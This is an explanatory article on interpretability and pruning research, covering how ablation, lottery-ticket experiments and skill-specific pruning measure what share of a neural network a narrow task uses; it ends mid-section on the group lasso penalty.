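# How much of a large neural network takes part in a narrow task

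## What it means for part of a network to take part in a task

A neural network does simple arithmetic with numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and a large language model has billions of them. When the model adds two numbers or closes a bracket, it runs most of this arithmetic whether or not the answer depends on it. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the network the answer depends on, usually by removing parts. Pruning means removing parts judged unimportant, and ablation means switching a part off only to see what changes. The remaining parts form a subnetwork. Its mask lists which parts are kept and which are switched off, and its sparsity is the share removed or set to zero.

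Two researchers can both be right when they report that very different shares of the same model take part in the same task, because "taking part" has several meanings.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing. Layers take their input from it ("read") and add their output to it ("write"), so it carries information between them.

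A layer has two stages. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the stream as it arrives, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention stage, Attn, consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from some token positions to others, and the outputs of the heads add up. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time:

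MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ turns the stream vector into a longer list of intermediate values. A nonlinear function σ acts on each value separately; ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative values with zero. W₂ then converts the result back to the width of the stream. Each intermediate value belongs to one neuron, or hidden unit, and its size on a given input is that neuron's activation.

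Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have contributed. In their survey of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additivity as the reason contributions can be studied separately. But the contributions are not independent, because later blocks take the stream as their input, and removing an early contribution also changes what those blocks compute.

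A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block with many parallel blocks called experts. For each token, a small extra layer, the router, scores the experts. Only the few with the highest scores run, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. By design, then, part of the network does not run for any given token. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every weight enters the calculation, even where the product is zero.

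### Active, necessary, sufficient, specific, unique

A part is *active* on an input if it produces a non-negligible signal. One run of the model is enough to record this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways in which weights can have no effect on an input. A ReLU neuron may receive a negative value and output zero, or the incoming vector may be orthogonal to the directions the weights respond to, so that the multiplication gives zero. A strongly active part may still make no difference to the answer, because nothing later responds to its signal on this task or because another part carries the same signal.

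A part is *necessary* if removing it damages the task, and *sufficient* if it performs the task with everything else switched off. A part can be one without being the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a unit C that receives signals from units A and B. If C needs both signals, A and B are each necessary, but neither is sufficient. If C needs only one of them, either A or B is sufficient, and neither is necessary. In the second case, an experimenter who removes one unit at a time will see no damage from removing A or B, even though removing both breaks the task.

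Necessity and sufficiency are also too easy to satisfy. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that the full model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. An informative answer must identify a part that is small as well as necessary and sufficient. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define several degrees of minimality for circuits. A circuit is a set of parts and connections identified as carrying out one behaviour, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces what the whole network does. A faithful circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part makes it unfaithful, subset-minimal if removing any group of its parts does, and cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer parts.

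Their example is a toy network that combines its parts by exclusive-or, so two equal signals cancel. The correct output is the second input, x₂. Suppose a circuit has three parts, one carrying x₂ and two carrying x₁. The circuit is locally minimal, meaning that removing any single part makes the output wrong. Removing one x₁ part, for instance, leaves the other uncancelled. But removing both x₁ parts leaves the x₂ part, which is enough for the task. A search that tests the removal of one part at a time would therefore stop at three parts when one is enough, so the share it reports is an upper limit on the smallest sufficient share.

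A part is *specific* to a task if removing it damages that task much more than others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measure this for a task A by taking the accuracy lost on A when they remove A's own circuit and subtracting the average accuracy lost on A when they remove other tasks' circuits. If the difference is near zero, A's circuit matters no more to A than the other circuits do. A part that handles basic grammar could be necessary for every task and specific to none. To test whether a circuit is necessary, Li and Subramani compare the damage from removing it with the damage from removing equally many randomly chosen parts of the same types, because removing a large enough piece of any network does some harm.

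A subnetwork is *unique* if no other subnetwork could play the same role. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use the statistical term "identifiability" for the requirement that a method's standards admit only one explanation of a fixed behaviour. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives a procedure for checking this in groups of neurons, which is to list the sets that produce an effect and contain no smaller set that also does, then look for two with no neuron in common. Ablation alone cannot establish uniqueness. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a change in the output after ablating a circuit shows that the ablation had an effect on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

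### A network of ten hidden units

A hypothetical small network has ten hidden units. Its task is to output "yes" if a text contains an unclosed bracket and "no" otherwise. It outputs "yes" whenever the signals of units 1, 2 and 3 add up to more than 0.75.

| Units | On the bracket task | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Each puts out 1 if a bracket is open, 0 if not | No further role |
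| 4, 5, 6 | Active whenever the text is English, with no effect on the answer | The choice between English and French words depends on them |
| 7, 8 | Always 0 | Active on computer code, where the output depends on them |
| 9, 10 | Always 0 | Always 0 |

All the bracket texts are in English, so six of the ten units fire on the task and the active share is 60%. Setting every unit except unit 1 to zero leaves a sum of 1 when a bracket is open and 0 when none is, so every answer is correct. The smallest sufficient share is therefore 10%. Units 2 and 3 each pass the same test alone, so there are three minimal subnetworks with no unit in common.

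No single unit is necessary, since the full network still gives the right answer after losing any one of the ten. It fails only if units 1, 2 and 3 are all removed. Pruning in order from unit 1 to unit 10, dropping each unit the task can spare, leaves only unit 3. Pruning in the opposite order leaves only unit 1. Each result is a subnetwork that does the task, but pruning hasn't shown that it is the only place where the full network does it.

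### Ways of switching a part off

Ablating part of a network means replacing its output with another value, because later parts still need an input. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the part's average output over a reference set of inputs. Patching uses the part's output on a different input, and is also called resample ablation when that input is drawn at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods with one that looks for the constant that reduces performance least.

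Whether a unit appears to take part in a task can depend on which value replaces its output. Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every input. It carries no information about the question, but training has fitted the later layers to a stream that includes this constant, so zeroing the unit may ruin the answer. Mean ablation and patching change nothing, because the unit's average and its value on any other input are also 5. Yavuz describes this mechanism for neurons whose signals barely vary from question to question. Zero ablation makes these neurons look essential, while the other methods show no sign that they carry anything specific to the question.

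Both verdicts are correct, because the methods delete different information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. Zero ablation also deletes the information that stays constant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that a zero is typically outside the network's normal range of values, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant part can disturb later parts that the task needs. A subnetwork therefore has to keep more parts to go on working under zero ablation, which raises the measured share.

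The 10% figure for the ten-unit network holds for zero ablation. Mean ablation instead sets the removed units to their averages over a set of reference texts. If half of those texts have an open bracket, units 1, 2 and 3 each average 0.5. Keeping only unit 1 then gives a sum of 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on a text with no open bracket, and the network wrongly outputs "yes". Keeping two of the three units lowers the sum to 0.5 and restores the right answer, so the smallest sufficient share is 20%. If every text in the experiment had an open bracket, the three averages would all be 1. Mean-ablating all three units would then have no effect, and they would seem unnecessary.

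The result of patching also depends on which run the activation is copied from. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying a part's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether the copied activation is sufficient to produce "Rome". In the bracket network, copying a 0 into any one of units 1, 2 and 3 on a text with an open bracket doesn't change the answer, so the necessity test would identify none of them. Copying a 1 into any one of them on a text without an open bracket flips the answer, so the sufficiency test would identify all three.

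Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Parts that process English, or detect that the answer should be a place, do the same work on both prompts, so patching misses them. Patching can also pick out parts that don't normally take part in the task. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) recounts the finding that a patch can change the output by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the information.

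### Share of what, and on which inputs

The percentage of a network that takes part in a task depends on what researchers count as a part. Li and Subramani examine the same models at two levels. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Ten per cent of the heads and blocks can contain far more or far less than 10% of the weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, for example, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the heads and blocks but hold most of the weights.

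Counting weights gives a still finer measure. In the MLP formula above, each neuron has one row of W₁ and one column of W₂, which together contain 8,000 weights if the model's stream is 4,000 numbers wide. If the task depends on only 400 of those weights, a count of neurons treats the neuron as fully used, while a count of weights treats it as 5% used. Papers also define "neuron" differently. Li and Subramani, and Yavuz, use it for an intermediate value inside an MLP block. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses it for each entry of the vectors that pass between layers, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons for the language model BERT-base.

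The range of inputs matters as much as the unit of counting. Suppose a network has 100 parts, and each of three prompts from one task depends on 20 of them. Ten of those parts are the same for all three prompts, and the other ten are used by that prompt alone. Each prompt then needs 20% of the network, but only 10% is common to all three, and 40% is needed by at least one. A wide enough range of tasks might need all 100 parts, even if each prompt needed only 20.

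The share of a network that takes part in a task depends on how one combines the results from different prompts. Li and Subramani extract a circuit for each prompt and keep the parts that recur in at least a chosen fraction of the circuits, so raising that fraction shrinks the result. The share also depends on which prompts represent the task, since according to Barez and colleagues, this research in practice treats a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. Mixture-of-experts models show the effect of combining inputs. If the router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token, one token uses 12.5% of the experts, but a page of text may well use all 64.

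### Shared parts and unused parts

One neuron may serve many tasks because a network can represent more features, meaning recognisable properties of the input, than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition. It works when few features are present at once, because their overlapping signals then seldom interfere. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons store three colours, with red as (1, 0), green as (−1/2, √3/2) and blue as (−1/2, −√3/2). As long as an input mixes at most two of the colours, the pair of numbers determines which. Zeroing the second neuron leaves red unchanged but turns green and blue into the same vector, (−1/2, 0), so one ablation damages two features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.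 Such neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also arise when features have non-overlapping directions that do not line up with the neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

A task's dormant capacity consists of the parts it seems not to need, which can be unused in three senses. An *idle* part makes no difference on any input. A *redundant* part carries a signal that other parts also carry. A part *reserved for other inputs* does nothing for this task but matters elsewhere. In the bracket network, unit 1 is sufficient for the task. Of the other nine units, 9 and 10 are idle, 2 and 3 are redundant, and 4 to 8 are reserved for other inputs, although three of these five fire throughout the bracket task.

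Deleting the idle units has no effect. Deleting the redundant units leaves the answers unchanged but makes them easier to disrupt. With three copies the sum is 3, far above the threshold of 0.75, but with one copy it is 1, so a disturbance of −0.3 is enough to flip a "yes" to a "no". If the reserved units are deleted, the network still gets a perfect score on brackets but can no longer detect when to write French or handle code.

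Dalvi and colleagues use "redundancy" more broadly. They separate general redundancy, which exists whatever the task, from task-specific redundancy, which includes neurons irrelevant to a given task. Their percentage of "redundant" neurons can therefore include both neurons that duplicate others and neurons that other tasks require.

Experiments can partly distinguish the three. Bushnaq and colleagues require that parts unused on an input be removable in any combination. Idle and reserved units pass this test on the bracket task. Units 1, 2 and 3 fail it because any two of them can be removed, but not all three. Distinguishing idle parts from reserved ones requires inputs from outside the task. A single input on which the output depends on a part proves that the part is not idle, but finding no effect on many inputs doesn't prove that it is idle, since the output may depend on it for an input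 not yet tested.

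## The lottery ticket experiments

Researchers have long been able to remove 90% of a trained network's weights without lowering its accuracy, if they then train the remaining weights a little longer. When they trained a network with only those weights from the start, it usually learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the small network could learn as well as the large one if each remaining weight started from the value it had before the large network was trained.

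### Frankle and Carbin's procedure

The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns a network with random initial weights θ₀ and a mask m of ones (weights kept) and zeros (weights removed). Multiplying the two entry by entry gives a sparse starting point, m ⊙ θ₀. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask with few ones such that training from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it happened to draw good initial values. They searched for tickets as follows:

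1. Give every weight a random value, and save these values.
2. Train the full network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up closest to zero (20% of them in the main experiment).
4. Reset the surviving weights to the values saved in step 1.
5. Train the smaller network, then go back to step 3.

Their simplest test used LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Seven rounds of removing 20% of the remaining weights left 21.1% of the original ones, slightly more than 0.8⁷ because they pruned the output layer more slowly. This subnetwork learned fastest of all, reaching its lowest error on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network, and it was also more accurate. Accuracy peaked at about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's when 13.5% of the weights remained, and fell back to the full network's level when 3.6% remained.

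To test whether the initial values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and drew new random values for the surviving weights. Accuracy then fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9% remained. The weights in winning tickets moved further during training than other weights did, so their initial values were not simply close to their final ones. Frankle and Carbin also tested three larger networks, with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The winning tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

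These percentages measure how much of a network is enough to *learn* a task. The surviving weights are trained again after the mask is applied, so the experiment doesn't test whether they were sufficient in the trained network, or which weights that network depended on. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training finds a well-initialised subnetwork and mainly trains that. If so, most of the other weights would be unnecessary. They labelled the conjecture untested, and the existence of winning tickets doesn't establish it.

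### Why larger networks needed a later starting point

The procedure worked less well on deeper image-recognition networks. In the 2018 experiments, it found no tickets in VGG-19 or ResNet-18 at their usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Starting the rate low and raising it gradually allowed the procedure to find tickets in VGG-19, but it found them in ResNet-18 only at a lower rate. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried the procedure on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The supposed ticket scored 73.7%, 2.4 points below the full network. A random mask of the same size scored 73.1%, so choosing the weights carefully improved the score by only 0.6 points.

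Their remedy, called rewinding, was to train the full network briefly, save its weights, and later reset the surviving weights to these values instead of the original random ones. To find out why this helped, they made two copies of a network at some step k and trained them on the same data in different orders, which gave final weights W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error of the blended networks αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α between 0 and 1. If the error stays flat along this line, the order of the data no longer affects which region of solutions training reaches, and they call the network stable. If the error rises in the middle, the copies have reached solutions that are not connected by a line of flat error.

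The sparse subnetworks of ResNet-20 became stable when rewound to 0.8% of the way through training, and those of ResNet-50 at 5.5%. At about the same points, they began to match the full network's accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the mask suits the solution reached in the run that produced it, and a subnetwork restarted too early can drift to a different solution. The close match in timing across several networks supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Either way, a ticket in a large network doesn't come from random initialization alone, because the weights it leaves out took part in the early training that made it work.

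In the same experiments, random subnetworks of VGG-16 matched the full network as long as they kept more than 16.8% of the weights, while those chosen by magnitude pruning matched it down to 1.2%. For ResNet-20 the limits were 80% and 13.4%. Since almost any fifth of VGG-16's weights is enough to learn its task, finding one such subnetwork doesn't show which weights matter.

### Tickets in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in missing words in text, a task called masked language modelling. Users then train it further on a narrower task. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) used the pre-trained weights of BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, as the starting values θ₀. They looked for tickets on ten narrower tasks and on masked language modelling itself, and found one for every task without rewinding. They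 removed between 40% and 90% of the weights, depending on the task.

| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| SQuAD: answering questions about a passage | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
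| WNLI: what does a pronoun refer to? | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Masked language modelling | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 |

In the control columns, a random mask on WNLI scores nearly as well as the full model, which itself does little better than guessing, so the 90% there mainly shows that there was little performance to lose. The same figure is much more informative on QQP, where a random mask lowers the score by 14 points.

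Chen and colleagues then fixed the sparsity at 70% and trained each task's ticket on the other tasks. Transfer counted as successful if the borrowed ticket did at least as well as the target task's own. They concluded that the masks are task-specific, because tickets from only three of the eleven tasks transferred to more than two others. But when they allowed a drop of 2.5 points, tickets from seven tasks transferred to at least half of the others. The masks for the narrower tasks also shared a large fraction of their removed weights. Most of the weights each mask kept were therefore useful to many tasks, and a smaller part accounted for the last few points of performance.

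Some of that difference may reflect a shortage of data, since a mask fitted to a few thousand examples may be partly arbitrary. Tickets from tasks with more training examples transferred better, and similarity between the tasks made no visible difference. The ticket from MNLI, which has 392,704 examples, transferred to four other tasks, while the ticket from MRPC, which has 3,680, transferred to one. The ticket from masked language modelling, which had by far the most data and had also produced the starting weights, transferred to every task.

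The choice of subnetwork mattered much less in one part of a parallel study, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky's *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020). Besides pruning single weights, they tried removing whole attention heads and MLP blocks. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, "good" and "bad" subnetworks performed comparably when whole parts were removed. Further training can make up for a poor choice of parts, just as randomly chosen subsets of a pretrained model can be enough for reinforcement learning.

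### Tickets that need no training

A second line of work did not train the weights at all. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that gave an untrained network with random weights 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%. They named these masks supermasks. Later authors call a subnetwork selected this way a strong lottery ticket.

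Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found much better subnetworks with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score, and each layer uses only its highest-scoring weights, for example the top 30%. Training adjusts the scores and leaves the weights fixed. A weight's score rises when its signal would push the next neuron's input in the direction that reduces the error. The scores of switched-off weights are updated in the same way, so those weights can return.

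On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues applied edge-popup to a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights. The 20.6 million weights it selected classified 73.3% of the test images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million weights, had the same accuracy. In the masked network, all weights in a layer had the same magnitude and only their signs were random. When the weights were drawn from a normal distribution instead, accuracy was 67.95%. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50 in the ordinary way gave 78.1%, 4.8 percentage points more than the best masked network.

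Ramanujan and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why such subnetworks exist. Let q be the tiny probability that any one subnetwork is good enough, and S the number of subnetworks. If we treat the subnetworks as independent draws, the probability that none is good enough is (1 − q)^S. S grows extremely fast with the width of the network, so this probability shrinks towards zero as the network widens.

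### The proof by adding up random numbers

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, proved a much more economical version. Their central idea concerns a single weight. Suppose the target network multiplies its input by 0.37, and the random network offers six parallel connections with these weights:

0.82, −0.61, 0.48, −0.27, 0.15, −0.93.

The network adds up whatever passes through the remaining connections. For the target of 0.37, keeping only the closest weight, 0.48, gives an error of 0.11, while keeping three weights gives exactly 0.82 + 0.48 − 0.93 = 0.37. If the target were −0.10 instead, 0.82 − 0.93 = −0.11 would miss it by only 0.01. The six weights in this example have 64 subsets, and for every target between −0.5 and 0.5, at least one subset adds up to within 0.06 of it.

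Each extra random number doubles the count of subsets, so coming within ε of a target takes on the order of log(1/ε) random numbers when subsets can be summed, compared with 1/ε when only a single number can be used. For an error of 0.001, that is roughly ten numbers instead of a thousand, up to constant factors. Pensia and colleagues extended this to whole networks with ReLU neurons. If the target has width d and depth l, a random network that is twice as deep and wider by a factor of order log(dl) very probably contains a close approximation to it, for a fixed error and probability of failure. The same random network works for every target of that size, each with its own mask. The theorem guarantees only that these masks exist. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

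These proofs did not cover attention, where the network multiplies two learned projections of its input together. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for attention. An attention head scores how relevant token j is to token i by computing xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ, up to a scaling factor, where W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. Pruning one random matrix cannot in general imitate an arbitrary matrix. But the score depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so Otsuka and colleagues treat the target's product as one matrix and approximate it with the product of two pruned random matrices. The same step works for the two matrices that determine a head's output. The random head's internal dimension must exceed the input dimension by a logarithmic factor. The result extends to whole transformers, but only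 those without the normalisation (rescaling) layers that practical language models have.

### How a mask search can create what it finds

Before the search, the random Wide ResNet-50 could not classify images. The search used labelled images to choose which 30% of its 69 million weights to keep, and recording that choice takes about 61 million bits. The masked network's ability comes from this choice as well as from the weights themselves. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a kind of training.

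This matters for trained networks too. Suppose a researcher searches over masks of a trained language model and finds 5% of its weights that close brackets correctly when all the others are zero. Those weights are sufficient for the task, but the full model may not use them to close brackets, because a search with enough freedom could build a bracket-closing network from weights that the full model uses for other things. Pensia and colleagues' theorem implies that a large enough random network has a mask that approximates a small bracket-closing network, and another mask that approximates a network that gets every bracket wrong. The same doubt applies to circuits that researchers find by learning masks.

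One reply is that trained networks should yield smaller or better subnetworks than random ones, and some results support this. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares published results on MNIST. A method that trains the weights reached 98.2% accuracy with 97.8% of the weights removed, while the paper's own search over frozen random weights reached 96% with 45% removed. But the two methods also used different searches and networks of different shapes, so training may not account for the whole gap.

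On CIFAR-10, edge-popup reached 88% accuracy with a random Wide ResNet-50 after removing half of the weights. Tsayag and Lindenbaum's method reached the same accuracy with 90.5% removed. The weights were random in both cases, so only the search had improved. Tsayag and Lindenbaum also found masks for random vision transformers. One masked transformer scored 80%, compared with 87.26% for the trained version.

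A fair control would run the same search, with the same data and accuracy target, on the trained network and an untrained copy. If the trained network needed 2% of its weights and the copy needed 40%, the difference would have to come from training. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is a stricter control than drawing new random ones, because it preserves the distribution of weight sizes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on MNLI, the ticket's mask scored 70.1% with shuffled weights, nine points more than with new random weights. Part of the pre-trained weights' advantage therefore comes from their sizes alone.

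The number of choices open to the search also matters. Searching for a mask over the 234 heads and blocks of the smallest model that Li and Subramani examined involves 234 yes-or-no decisions, which leaves far less room to build a new ability than a mask over 69 million weights. Even a subnetwork that passes all these controls might be a spare copy, and Li and Subramani's removal test is a way to check whether the full network depends on it.

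### What a winning ticket preserves

Experiments on networks small enough to inspect show that mask and weights can interact in surprising ways. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to answer "yes" when all four inputs in at least one of several groups are true. The inputs first pass through a matrix that mixes them, so the individual weights look meaningless. Multiplying the weights by that matrix shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original input. After training, some neurons respond positively to all four members of a group and so detect that group. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes.

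In one run, the full trained network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest 25% of its hidden-layer weights, without further training, lowered this to 72.5%. Applying the same mask to the untrained initial weights gave 85.6%, and training the resulting network raised this to 96.3%. Before further training, the masked network was therefore more accurate with random weights than with the trained weights used to choose the mask. Each neuron's response to an input is a sum over many weights, so removing three quarters of them changes every response. In the initial network, this happened to create many new codes. The ticket was a good starting point for training, but keeping only its weights did not preserve the trained network's accuracy.

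Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a winning ticket preserves a set of near-codes from which training can build compatible detectors. After the ticket had trained, a detector for a given group was often present but on a different neuron. To check that the mask mattered, they compared three networks with 256 hidden-layer weights each, and included the full wide network, with 512, for reference:

| Network | Weights in the hidden layer | Test accuracy |
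|---|---|---|
| Narrow, nothing removed | 256 | 70.7% |
| Wide, random mask | 256 | 73.6% |
| Wide, ticket from the initial weights | 256 | 76.7% |
| Wide, nothing removed | 512 | 77.1% |

Spreading the weights over more neurons accounts for about half of the ticket's advantage over the narrow network, and choosing the right weights accounts for the other half. At the start, about 37% of all positions were near-codes in both the ticket and the random mask. Among the positions that later became codes, however, 69% began as near-codes in the ticket and 55% under the random mask. The trained ticket nearly matched the wide network's accuracy but reproduced 53% of its codes on the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

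### Frankle's later view

Lottery tickets did not become a practical way to train networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept the evidence that tickets exist in many networks. But finding one still requires training the full network first, and methods that try to identify tickets in advance have made limited progress. They add that it is unclear how much time scattered zeros could save on current hardware. They quote Frankle as saying in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets, because more interesting problems were available. He still thought the original paper held lessons for how to do science.

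## Pruning a general model down to one skill

Researchers can start from a finished general model, remove the parts that one skill seems not to need, and test what remains. To find a lottery ticket, they instead retrain the surviving weights from early values. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) pruned general models because they wanted small specialised ones. A coding assistant built on a general model also stores Roman history and cooking recipes, which make it more expensive to run and may make it harder to inspect.

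### Scoring each part of the network

Michaud and colleagues divide the weights into groups, usually one per neuron. A neuron's group contains the weights leading into it, its bias and the weights leading out. The *ablation score* of a group g is the size of the change in the average loss (the model's error measure) on the narrow task when every weight in the group becomes zero:

s_g = | E[ L(θ) − L(θ*_g) ] |

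Here θ is all the weights, θ*_g is the same weights with group g set to zero, and E is the average over examples of the task. Pruning removes the lowest-scoring groups first.

Suppose the loss is 1.30, and removing neuron A, B or C alone changes it to 1.31, 1.50 or 1.20. Their scores are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.10, so A is removed first. C is next, even though removing it alone improves the result, because the score measures only the size of the change. Scoring each one separately also misses redundancy. If the loss counted wrong answers, all ten units of the bracket network would score zero, because removing any one of them would leave the count unchanged.

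Measuring the scores directly takes a separate test for every neuron, which is too slow for a language model. For large models, Michaud and colleagues estimate them with an *attribution score*. The gradient ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight θᵢ changes, and removing the weight changes it by −θᵢ. Adding the products over the group gives

ŝ_g = | Σ_{i∈g} (∂L/∂θᵢ)(−θᵢ) |

One gradient calculation supplies the terms for every group. But the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as a weight goes from its current value to zero. Michaud and colleagues compared estimated and measured scores in Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.80 for MLP neurons and only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. Removing a dimension means removing every weight that reads from it or writes to it.

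### A skill that depends on simpler skills

One alternative to pruning is to train a small network on the narrow task alone. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, called compositional multitask sparse parity, on which this approach fails. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few digits, called control bits, select one or more subtasks, each with its own task bits later in the string. The correct answer is 0 if the selected task bits contain an even number of ones, and 1 if odd.

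For example, take three subtasks with three task bits each, and the task bits 110 100 111:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 110 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | 110 100 111 | 6 | 0 |

The first row is a simple subtask and the other two are composites. The network has to learn from examples which bits belong to which subtask. This is hard because flipping any one of the relevant bits flips the answer, so a network that has identified all but one of them still does no better than guessing.

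The main experiment had four subtasks of four bits each and a composite task that required the parity of all 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, with different random starting weights, on a mixture of all five tasks. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, most of them within 200 million. When the training data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples.

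A plausible explanation is that the first layer learns the four simple parities and the second combines them, which reduces a 16-bit problem to a 4-bit one. Networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite more slowly and less often, in 19 of 40 runs. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's number of weights didn't help (16 of 40 runs).

Learning a task can therefore require much broader skills than performing it. Michaud and colleagues call their example fairly contrived and note that many narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, learn well without broad training on text. But when a skill depends on broad training, a developer who wants a model with only that skill has to extract it from a general model.

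### Two skills in the same neurons

Extracting one skill from a network would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To check this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two composite tasks, one made of subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and the other of subtasks 3, 4 and 5. They then pruned neurons according to their ablation scores on the first composite, hoping to keep that task and remove the other.

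Accuracy on the first composite fell quickly as pruning removed neurons, but another 1,000 training steps on that composite restored accuracy even at much higher sparsity. Since 1,000 steps are too few to learn the composite from scratch, the pruned network must have kept part of the mechanism. Even at the highest sparsity from which the first composite could recover, a little training could often restore some accuracy on the second.

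How much came back depended strongly on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In some networks, pruning for one composite reliably removed the other, but in others the two remained entangled, and some neurons had high ablation scores for subtasks from both families. The tasks, architecture and training method were the same in each case, so the skills alone don't determine how much they overlap. A measurement on one network may not hold for another trained in the same way.

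Michaud and colleagues could reduce the entanglement by training the network further with a penalty called the *group lasso*:

R(θ) = Σ_g √( Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ² )

Training then minimises L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root gives the length of each group's vector of weights, so the penalty pulls every neuron's weights towards zero with the same force, however small they already are. Shrinking a neuron that helps with the task raises L, which counteracts the pull, but the weights of a neuron that doesn't help all shrink to zero together.

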